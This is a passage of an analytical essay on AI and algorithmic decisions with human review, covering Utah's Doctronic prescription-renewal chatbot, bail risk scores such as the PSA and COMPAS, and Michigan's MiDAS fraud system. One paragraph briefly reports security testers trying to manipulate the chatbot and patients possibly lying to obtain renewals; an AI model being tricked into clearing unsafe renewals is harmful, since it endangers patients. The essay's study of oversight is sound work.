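Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions, and asks patients what the drug is for, how they take it, whether it still works, and whether they have had side effects or new symptoms. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in their health, and any blood tests that were due.

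Several things send the case to a doctor:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The patient's answers conflict, fall outside clinical guidelines or suggest that the drug is causing a complication.
- The patient asks for a doctor, or the pharmacist has a concern.

If the software can't read the label or match the name, it turns the patient away with an email address for technical support. This avoids a wrong prescription, but nobody takes over, so a patient who is almost out of tablets still has to find a doctor.

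Most of these triggers depend on what the patient says. Surescripts lists the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, but not test results or doctors' notes. A patient on an antidepressant may not mention a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsuitable. A hospital doctor may have stopped a drug that still looks active in the database. In its memo, the office gives examples of both kinds and concedes that a full medical record helps most with long-term illness.

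Even so, the office decided not to require access to patients' records. It cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut many of them out. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access to their records or offer a free video visit, and note the reason if they refuse both.

### How the doctors step back

The agreement has three phases:

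| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | A sample of 5% to 10% each month |

Published accounts of these phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relayed a Politico story, reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean 2,250 checks across the agreement's nine classes. The agreement requires 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of only 10% of cases. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the numbers may change again.

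Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 3/250 = 1.2%

If 250 checks find no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is about 1.2%. Software that made a serious error in 1.2% of renewals would still pass 250 checks without one about one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 checks are too few to show that.

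At 100,000 renewals a year (an invented figure), a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors a year. If phase two also had no serious errors, the upper bound would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24%, which is up to 240 serious errors a year. Lowering the bound to ten a year would take 30,000 checks without a serious error.

The calculation ignores differences in risk between drugs. A mistake with a blood thinner can kill, while one with a hay fever tablet usually matters little. Five of the 192 drugs are blood thinners or related drugs that prevent clots. If requests were spread evenly over the list, only about seven of the first 250 would be for one of these, and seven checks without an error leave an upper bound of 35% on the error rate. Counting 250 checks for each class of drug, as Politico described, would therefore be a better rule than the one in the agreement.

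The calculation also assumes that the doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound roughly doubles. The bound applies only to the version of the software they checked, so the count should in principle restart after any change that affects which renewals the software approves.

Monthly sampling in phase three is a much weaker safeguard. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in ten of them. In about 60% of months, a 5% sample would include none of those ten. When it did include one, the patient might already have been taking the drug for weeks. Sampling can eventually show that the software has become worse, but it does little for patients harmed before then.

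The agreement lists things to measure before moving on, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them. So the state has to decide, after seeing the results, what counts as safe enough. It would be better to set a number beforehand, as the researchers did in the MASAI trial of breast screening.

### What agreement with doctors shows

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care visits by phone or video, which both of the company's founders co-wrote. The software's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%, or all but four. In 36% of the cases where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the software's.

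This is weak evidence about renewals. Urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether an old treatment still suits the patient. The study also measured agreement, which can be high even if the software is useless as a safeguard. If one renewal in 100 is dangerous and doctors refuse exactly those, a program that approves everything will match the doctors' decisions 99% of the time and catch none of the dangerous ones. A comparison of treatment plans also can't support the claim that the software is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded the company, made to Politico.

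The results of the programme's first five months, which the state published in May, are more relevant because they concern real renewals. Per 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out as follows:

- The software recommended renewing 720. The doctor agreed with about 655 of these and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65.
- A second doctor looked at the disputed cases and usually thought the renewal was fine. That left about 22 that neither doctor approved.
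- The software passed 280 to a doctor, who thought this was right in about 193 cases and overcautious in 87.

The second review raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%, but the rate could not have fallen, because the second doctor reviewed only the disagreements. A fairer check would also have included some of the renewals that the first doctor had approved.

The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered, so they couldn't see anything that the software failed to ask about or the patient left out. They presumably also knew what the software had recommended, so automation bias may have made them more likely to agree. The state has since begun an independent review. Comparing a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records would be a good way to find what the software missed.

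The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page on the programme's progress, reports that no serious safety incident had come to the state's attention after about three months. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between software and doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. These results are reassuring about sudden harm, such as a bad drug interaction, but less so about harm that might take more than three months to appear, such as the effects of a blood pressure tablet that no longer suits a patient's failing kidneys.

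Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been overcautious about. The state's office seems less keen, calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The office has the better case for now, because a needless referral takes a doctor a few minutes, while a wrong clearance can do much more harm, as in cancer screening.

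Outside security testers also tried to manipulate the chatbot and reported potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. Blocking those drugs removes the most obvious reason to trick the chatbot. But a patient who just wants their tablets can still deny having side effects, and a chatbot is less likely to detect this than a doctor who can see the patient.

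### The doctors' objections and the case for access

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that patients who miss these checks may stay on outdated treatment for years.

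The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still checking every renewal, and that the state could cancel the programme at any time. These points answer the board's concern well for phase one, but the concern applies mainly to later phases.

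The American College of Physicians objected to renewals without a doctor's review at the time of renewal in a letter to the board's chair, and wrote that agreement rates do not by themselves establish that the software is safe to use independently. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, when someone has to work out whether the drug caused it.

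Supporters reply that many renewals get no such attention now. According to the office's memo, a covering doctor in an ordinary clinic often works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, typically for 30 days, without reaching the prescriber. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors, and the chatbot is available at any hour.

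Going without medicine can also harm patients. The memo cites estimates that link failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. Easier renewals could prevent only part of this. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including cases where patients can't afford the drug.

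The board and the state disagree about L_person, the switching rule's term for the expected loss if the decision stays with a person. The board has in mind a doctor who reassesses the patient, while the state is thinking of a hurried doctor, or a patient who can't get an appointment and runs out of tablets. Both kinds of case exist, but we can't learn from the programme which is more common, because it has no comparison group of similar patients who renew in the usual way. The office said in the spring that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

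### Who is liable

Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Under the agreement, Doctronic is responsible for monitoring its software, must cover the state's licensing division and AI office against claims, and is not protected from lawsuits by patients. The state has promised not to discipline the company for renewing prescriptions without a licence. It has made a similar promise to doctors whose names are used for the renewals but who never deal with the patient.

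Doctronic's own terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, on the grounds that the software was exercising clinical judgement. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the software, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether a company is responsible in the way a doctor would be, mostly because nobody has brought them the question.

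### Federal law on software that prescribes

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah can waive only its own laws, and under the agreement, Doctronic is responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. The company regards its software as practising medicine, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had approached the FDA.

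The FDA's exemption for advisory software seems hard to apply here, because no professional makes the decision in phase three. Yet the agency told Politico in January that the matter was outside its purview. Another edition of the Associated Press story, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), reported that by July the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might keep deferring to the states, as it has over medical marijuana, or later require the software to comply. Doctronic is therefore relying on the agency's restraint, which could end without any change in the law.

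Medical regulators have no standard for such software either. In June, representatives of the national federation of state medical boards told Utah's board that their guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a doctor, and that they had written none for AI that acts alone (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

### Changes and new programmes

In May the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs from the list. It also wanted the chatbot to ask patients about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations before each renewal of three anti-clotting drugs, and to call in a doctor after any "yes". Patients on these drugs would have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. These changes are sensible, though it is odd that they came four months after launch. The state has since dropped two drugs from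 the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year. HealthDay reported in early November 2026 that the state had kept the programme, but did not say whether it had extended the agreement. Doctronic has also held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri.

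On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, including a second renewal service, from August AI. The service starts with about 148 drugs, and the state promises outside evaluators, clearer liability terms and better links to medical records, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. In another pilot, Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Physical therapists will review the plans at first.

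The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic by having its software write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' within about a week. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% each month. This time the company met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

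One hundred checks without an error leave an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, more than twice the bound for Doctronic's first phase. That is probably acceptable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling. It would be far too high for blood thinners, for which Doctronic's 250 checks would be too few even if they had all been on blood thinners.

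## Bail decisions: when judges overrule a risk score

Doctronic plans to withdraw its doctors in stages, but in the many American courts that use risk scores for bail, a judge makes every decision. Soon after an arrest, the judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial, must first pay a sum of money (cash bail), or must stay in jail. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges may overrule it and often do, so court records contain thousands of overrides that researchers can compare with what happened next.

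### A points table

The best-known score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Dozens of American jurisdictions give it to judges, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal record. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets out the formula, which does not use race, ethnicity or geography.

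The score for missing court depends on only four of the nine facts. A pending charge adds one point, and so does any earlier conviction. One missed court date in the past two years adds two points, two or more add four, and any older missed date adds one. Someone with a pending charge and one recent missed date has three of a possible seven points, which a table converts to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The PSA scores the risk of a new arrest in the same way and also includes a yes-or-no flag for violence.

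The PSA is a weighted sum, unlike a neural network. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), its developers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression and rounded them to whole numbers. A judge can redo the sum in a minute and notice, for example, that one of the convictions belongs to someone else. But a score that is easy to check can still be a weak predictor. A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

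The PSA only produces scores. Each county writes a table, or matrix, that turns them into advice such as "release" or "require cash bail", so the advice includes local policy on how much risk to accept. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022), which publishes guidance on the PSA, tells counties never to put detention or financial conditions in the matrix, but the counties in the two randomised trials described below did recommend cash bail. A judge who overrules such advice may agree with the risk estimate and disagree only with the county's policy.

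### COMPAS and the Loomis case

COMPAS, a commercial rival, is harder to check. NAPSA, an association of pretrial services agencies, quotes researchers who complain that its maker refuses to share the factors, their weights or the scaling. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest that it is also close to a simple weighted sum. Defendants can't see how it works because it is a trade secret, not because the mathematics is too complicated.

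Eric Loomis challenged this secrecy after a Wisconsin judge saw a COMPAS report rating him as high risk and sentenced him to six years in prison. He argued that he could not contest a score without knowing how the company calculated it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal without a dissent. The case concerned sentencing, not bail, but it is still the leading American decision on what judges must do when they use such a score.

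The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS on several conditions. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report containing the score must carry a written warning that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups, not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Justice Shirley Abrahamson added in a separate opinion that the judge must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record.

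Taken literally, these conditions leave little room for the score to affect a sentence. If the other reasons support the sentence by themselves, the judge could have imposed it without COMPAS. If they don't, the sentence depends on the score, which the court forbids. A score might still prompt a judge to look harder at a case, but the written warning doesn't help with that, because it is the same in every report and can't show which scores are wrong.

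### When an override helps

Suppose the advice is simply "release" or "detain", and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A judge overrules the advice in n cases, and the advice was wrong in a share q of them. Following it would have led to qn mistakes, while overruling it leads to (1 − q)n. The overrides therefore help only if

q > 1/2

A judge can improve on a risk score without being more accurate overall, as long as she is more accurate in the cases where she overrules it. If the score is right 80% of the time and she overrules it in 100 cases chosen at random, she corrects about 20 mistakes and makes about 80 new ones. To break even, she has to find cases in which the score is wrong half the time.

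The two mistakes are rarely equally bad. Let D be the harm of detaining someone who would have behaved, F the harm of releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and p the probability that this defendant would do so. Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of pF, and detaining them costs (1 − p)D, so detention is better when

p > D / (D + F)

This moves the line in opposite directions for harsh and lenient overrides:

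| Harm of a needless detention compared with a wrongful release | Overruling "release" helps if the advice is wrong in more than | Overruling "detain" helps if the advice is wrong in more than |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% of cases | 67% of cases |
| Equally bad | 50% | 50% |
| Three times as bad | 75% | 25% |
| Nine times as bad | 90% | 10% |

Suppose a judge thinks jailing a harmless person is nine times as bad as releasing a dangerous one. She can be right to overrule a "detain" recommendation even if the score is correct in 85% of the cases where she does so. Counting her mistakes would make her look incompetent, although she is acting sensibly on her own view of the harms. A fair test of judges therefore has to measure their predictive accuracy separately from how strict they want to be.

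### Nobody sees what a detained person would have done

Researchers can check a lenient override by seeing whether the released defendant turns up in court. After a harsh override the defendant is in jail, so nobody can observe what they would have done if released. This is called the selective-labels problem, and it also affects what judges learn from experience, because they may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but never find out that a detained one would have been harmless.

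Researchers can't assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. The judge may have detained them because of something the score doesn't include, such as a threat to a witness. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 98%, assuming that nobody in jail would have misbehaved if released, to zero, assuming that everybody would have.

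Researchers can estimate the risk of some detained defendants by comparing judges. In an invented example, a court assigns cases at random, so two judges see similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, of whom 14 misbehave, and the strict judge releases 70 out of 100, of whom 9 misbehave. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would, then 5 of the 20 extra people released misbehave. The defendants whom only the strict judge would detain therefore have a risk of about 25%.

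Judges disagree about whom to release, so Angelova and colleagues used a method that does not assume they agree. For each judge, they plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant had been released.

### What a better ranking could achieve

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to compare New York City's judges with a machine-learning model. The model was a large set of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. In simulations, releasing people according to the model's predictions, starting with those it rated lowest-risk, could have cut crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

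According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the study also found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offences and to treat low-risk people charged with serious ones as dangerous. The additional people whom stricter judges jailed came from all levels of risk, not just the highest.

These gains show what would happen if courts always followed the model, which no court did. In a later, more cautious analysis of the same data, also covered in the review, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing all of their decisions was better depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

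### Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail but left the final decision to them. It made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson, who examined more than a million criminal cases, found in 2018 that judges changed how they set bail but that the number of people released rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits, and missed court dates and pretrial crime rose a little.

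Statewide averages concealed that the law's effect differed from place to place, depending on which judges applied it. Before the law took effect, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be jailed before trial than urban and suburban defendants. The gap then shrank and later reversed, according to a passage from Stevenson quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026).

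Alex Albright found a similar pattern by race in a 2019 study of Kentucky. Judges in counties with more white residents adopted the lenient default more readily, which widened the statewide gap between black and white defendants. Individual judges were also more likely to overrule the default for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Leaving race out of the score can't prevent this, because the difference arises when judges decide whom to make exceptions for.

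Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of the advice from that of the score. Kentucky's judges could already see the scores before June 2011, when they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants below a certain score, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), from the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous. Albright finds that for defendants close to the cut-off, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%, even though it gave judges no new information about risk. She suggests that the advice made mistakes less damaging to judges, because a judge who has followed the official recommendation is easier to defend if the defendant commits a crime. If so, some harsh decisions reflect fear of blame more than any belief about the defendant.

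Virginia had a similar experience with a sentencing score. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges there used it less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as evidence against automation bias in court. The finding suggests that judges soon feel free to ignore a score, but it doesn't show whether they do so in the right cases.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The strongest evidence that overrides reduce accuracy comes from Angelova and colleagues' study of one city. Judges there handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020 with the help of a local points table, and overruled 18% of its recommendations. The table predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so there was one agreed measure of success.

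Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, to avoid penalising judges for being strict or lenient. A judge who released 80% of defendants was compared with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If she ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did, she and the rule would perform equally well, however many people she jailed.

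On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than a rule that picked people at random, but this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points and a rough 95% interval from 41% to 97%.

About 15.9% of the people released misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. The judges released 83% of defendants, so at face value the people they jailed had a risk of only about 9%, well below that of the people they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so the 1.2-point gap could be due to chance. Even if the two rates were equal, the judges' decisions would not, on the whole, have separated risky people from safe ones. By the formula above, jailing someone with a 14.7%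 risk makes sense only if a wrongful release is at least 5.8 times as harmful as a needless detention.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the rest and overruled the score about as often. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic factors such as race, than the weaker judges did. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

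The method can't prove that the weaker judges predicted badly, because they may have been pursuing aims that the law forbids. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for violent crime alone and again with each offence weighted by its social cost, and the results barely changed. Luck also seems unlikely to explain the pattern, since judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second.

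### Two randomised trials

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a more direct test from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court officials who set bail received the PSA and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the officials moved modestly towards the advice. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, for example, 45% were released without paying when the official had the PSA, compared with 58% when the official did not.

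The PSA did not improve outcomes. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had found tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

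*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data on 1,891 of these cases to test whether the PSA would have done better alone. It would probably have done worse, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved without it. The data did not favour following the PSA alone at any weighting tested, from treating a needless cash bail as a hundredth as bad as a missed risk to treating it as a hundred times as bad. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also too harsh when given the same facts, though it is now too old to be much of a guide to current models.

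The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the county's recommendations as written, including its policy on when to demand cash. Even if a score ranked people better than a judge does, the recommendations based on it could be worse than the judge's decisions if the county had set its thresholds too low. The PSA also seems to have ranked people poorly in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score.

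The newest trial, by Imai and colleagues, took place in four counties in Utah, where judges made the first decision from paper files with no hearing. The proportions below come from the counts and percentages in the three studies, for cases in which the judge had seen the score:

| Place | Judges overruled advice to release | Judges overruled stricter advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
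| Dane County | 11% | 48% |
| Utah | 72% | 16% |

The stricter recommendation was detention in the mid-Atlantic city and mostly cash bail in the other two places. Judges in Dane County mostly used their discretion to let people go, while those in Utah used it to require cash bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, harsh and lenient overrides were about equally common (roughly 10% and 9% of all cases) because the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention. Utah judges who had not seen the PSA disagreed with "release" in about 80% of cases, even more often than those who had, so seeing it seems to have made judges somewhat more lenient.

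Among people in Utah whom the PSA would have released, 14.8% of those given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 11.8% of those the judge released. The gap is smaller than one might expect if the judges were good at spotting hidden risk. But cash bail could itself have changed the outcome, for example by keeping someone in jail, so the comparison can't show how well the judges spotted that risk.

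Imai and colleagues think this exposes a general flaw in risk scores. A score predicts what will happen if the court does nothing, but a judge needs to know what cash bail would change. Some defendants will behave with or without cash bail, and some will offend regardless. Cash bail stops a third group from offending but leads a fourth to offend, perhaps because a person who can't pay loses their job while in jail. Two defendants with the same score may belong to different groups, so a judge who treats them differently isn't necessarily being inconsistent.

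Danser and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of the people arrested in Dane County would misbehave without cash bail but not with it. If that is right, 100 cash bail orders given to average defendants prevent misconduct in about five cases, so the benefit in each case would have to justify the harm of 20 orders. They give this small effect as one likely reason why the PSA changed nothing, along with its poor prediction of risk. Even a perfect risk score could not have achieved much if the decision it was meant to improve made so little difference.

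### Mistakes or mercy

The case against overriding a bail score is strong where the law allows judges to consider only risk and the score ranks people well. Elsewhere, a judge might release a single parent because jail would leave the children with nobody. She thinks the harm D is greater for this defendant, which justifies release under the formula even if the score is right about the risk p. A score that measures only p can't take this harm into account, and researchers who count only missed court dates and arrests will record her decision as an error.

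Whether a judge may be merciful depends on the decision. The law in the mid-Atlantic city ruled out mercy at the bail stage, but judges may consider much more when they pass sentence. Sentencing judges in Virginia were often lenient with young defendants, although youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that strictly following the score would have led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment overall, with slightly more reoffending. People who think the young are less to blame for their crimes could reasonably prefer the judges' decisions.

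The same discretion that allowed mercy also allowed racial bias, which is much harder to defend. Race predicted departures from Virginia's score, with black defendants receiving longer sentences. A general rule allowing or banning overrides can't keep the mercy and remove the bias. A court could let only the best judges overrule the score. But even with more than three years of data, Angelova and colleagues could only estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, not reliably identify which ones.

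Courts may find it easier to evaluate the reasons for overrides than to evaluate the judges who make them. If a court required judges to record why they overruled a score, it could combine all the cases in which any judge cited the same reason, such as an out-of-state address. Random assignment of cases to judges would then help the court estimate how risky those defendants were, and it could tell judges to stop relying on reasons that don't help predict risk. When the reason is mercy rather than risk, the court could only estimate how many more missed court dates and new crimes result, and legislators would have to decide whether judges may overrule scores for that reason.

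## Automated decisions about people and the right to human review

A bail judge who disagrees with a risk score can overrule it before anyone goes to jail. Many people accused of unemployment fraud in Michigan between October 2013 and August 2015 had no such protection. A computer system, MiDAS, issued fraud findings against them, fined them and collected the money, often before any person had looked at the case. The state later rechecked the findings, including those its staff had worked on, which gives us a rough idea of how much difference staff involvement made.

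### Michigan's fraud findings

The state adopted MiDAS after the 2008 financial crisis, when its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Five claimants later sued two companies that had worked on the system. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked:

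1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages that employers reported and the benefits that people claimed.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. If no answer came within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it found that the claimant had lied on purpose. Some answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant added that the mistake was unintentional.
4. It demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
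5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, it took the money from tax refunds, and the agency could then take the rest from wages.

Intent is what separates fraud from a mistake, and MiDAS had no means of assessing it.

The agency eventually reviewed every fraud finding from the period that the claimant had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

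| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put in its headline, covers only the first 22,427 automated findings that the agency rechecked, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. If the final total includes all of those cases, about 75% of the remaining automated findings were reversed.

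The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not owed but had not meant to cheat. Treating them as if they had was still a serious error, because it added a large penalty to the debt.

The table can't establish that involving a person halved the error rate, because the agency did not refer cases to investigators at random. The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out any accusation that an investigator had dropped. Suppose that 85 of every 100 accusations were wrong in both groups. If investigators had dropped 73 of the 85 wrong ones and none of the 15 right ones, 12 wrong and 15 right would have remained, and 44% of the findings would still have been wrong. The investigators may therefore have stopped many more bad accusations than the table suggests, or very few if their cases were stronger to begin with.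 In either case, 44% of investigators' fraud findings were reversed.

### Why the findings that staff made were still wrong

Most of these errors came from a rule that staff and computer shared. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency often spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. A person who was out of work for six weeks and then worked for seven would appear to have worked for all 13, so the benefits from the first six weeks looked like fraud. In the case of Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, the agency recorded wages of exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. It demanded $4,706 in benefits and a penalty of $18,824. (Cole denied knowing about the accusation but later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her own case is disputed.)

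Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), breaks down the errors in cases with some staff involvement. Of the 14,454 cases reviewed by then, the agency had reversed 6,872, 72% of them because wages had been averaged. Without those, the reversal rate would have been about 13%. A caseworker who checked the computer's arithmetic would have found no error, because the mistake was averaging the wages at all. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

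Staff who decided cases also used the same "logic trees", or chains of yes-or-no rules, as the software. If a claimant had not replied, the rules required a finding of fraud. Human review was therefore of little use, because staff mostly could not reach a different answer from the software.

A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval to depart from a recommendation, but not to follow it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because it seemed too punitive. The court's opinion does not establish that the agency adopted the approval rule. But the advice shows how an organisation can keep a person in the process and still make it harder for that person to disagree, which raises C in the switching rule given earlier.

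It was not always clear whether a person had made the decision. In one claimant's case, a state witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the computer log listed them under "batch", the label for automatic processing. That processing had moved the cases from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In another case, an employee typed in answers a man had given on a questionnaire two years earlier and opened the files, and about four hours later the software found him guilty.

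Michigan switched off the automatic findings in August 2015. Since then, trained staff have investigated and decided every case, contacting the claimant or employer where necessary, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The state later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. David Blanchard, a lawyer for claimants, told Metro Times that people were now applying many of the same abusive standards. He had an interest in winning his case, but the 44% figure makes his complaint plausible.

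The right to appeal did little to correct these mistakes. Claimants appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings from the period, although the agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that were not appealed. Many claimants did not learn of the accusation in time to appeal because the agency had sent notices to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. Some learned of the debt when their tax refund did not arrive.

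The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022) and ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. A court approved the settlement in January 2024, almost nine years after the case began.

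### What Article 22 of the GDPR covers

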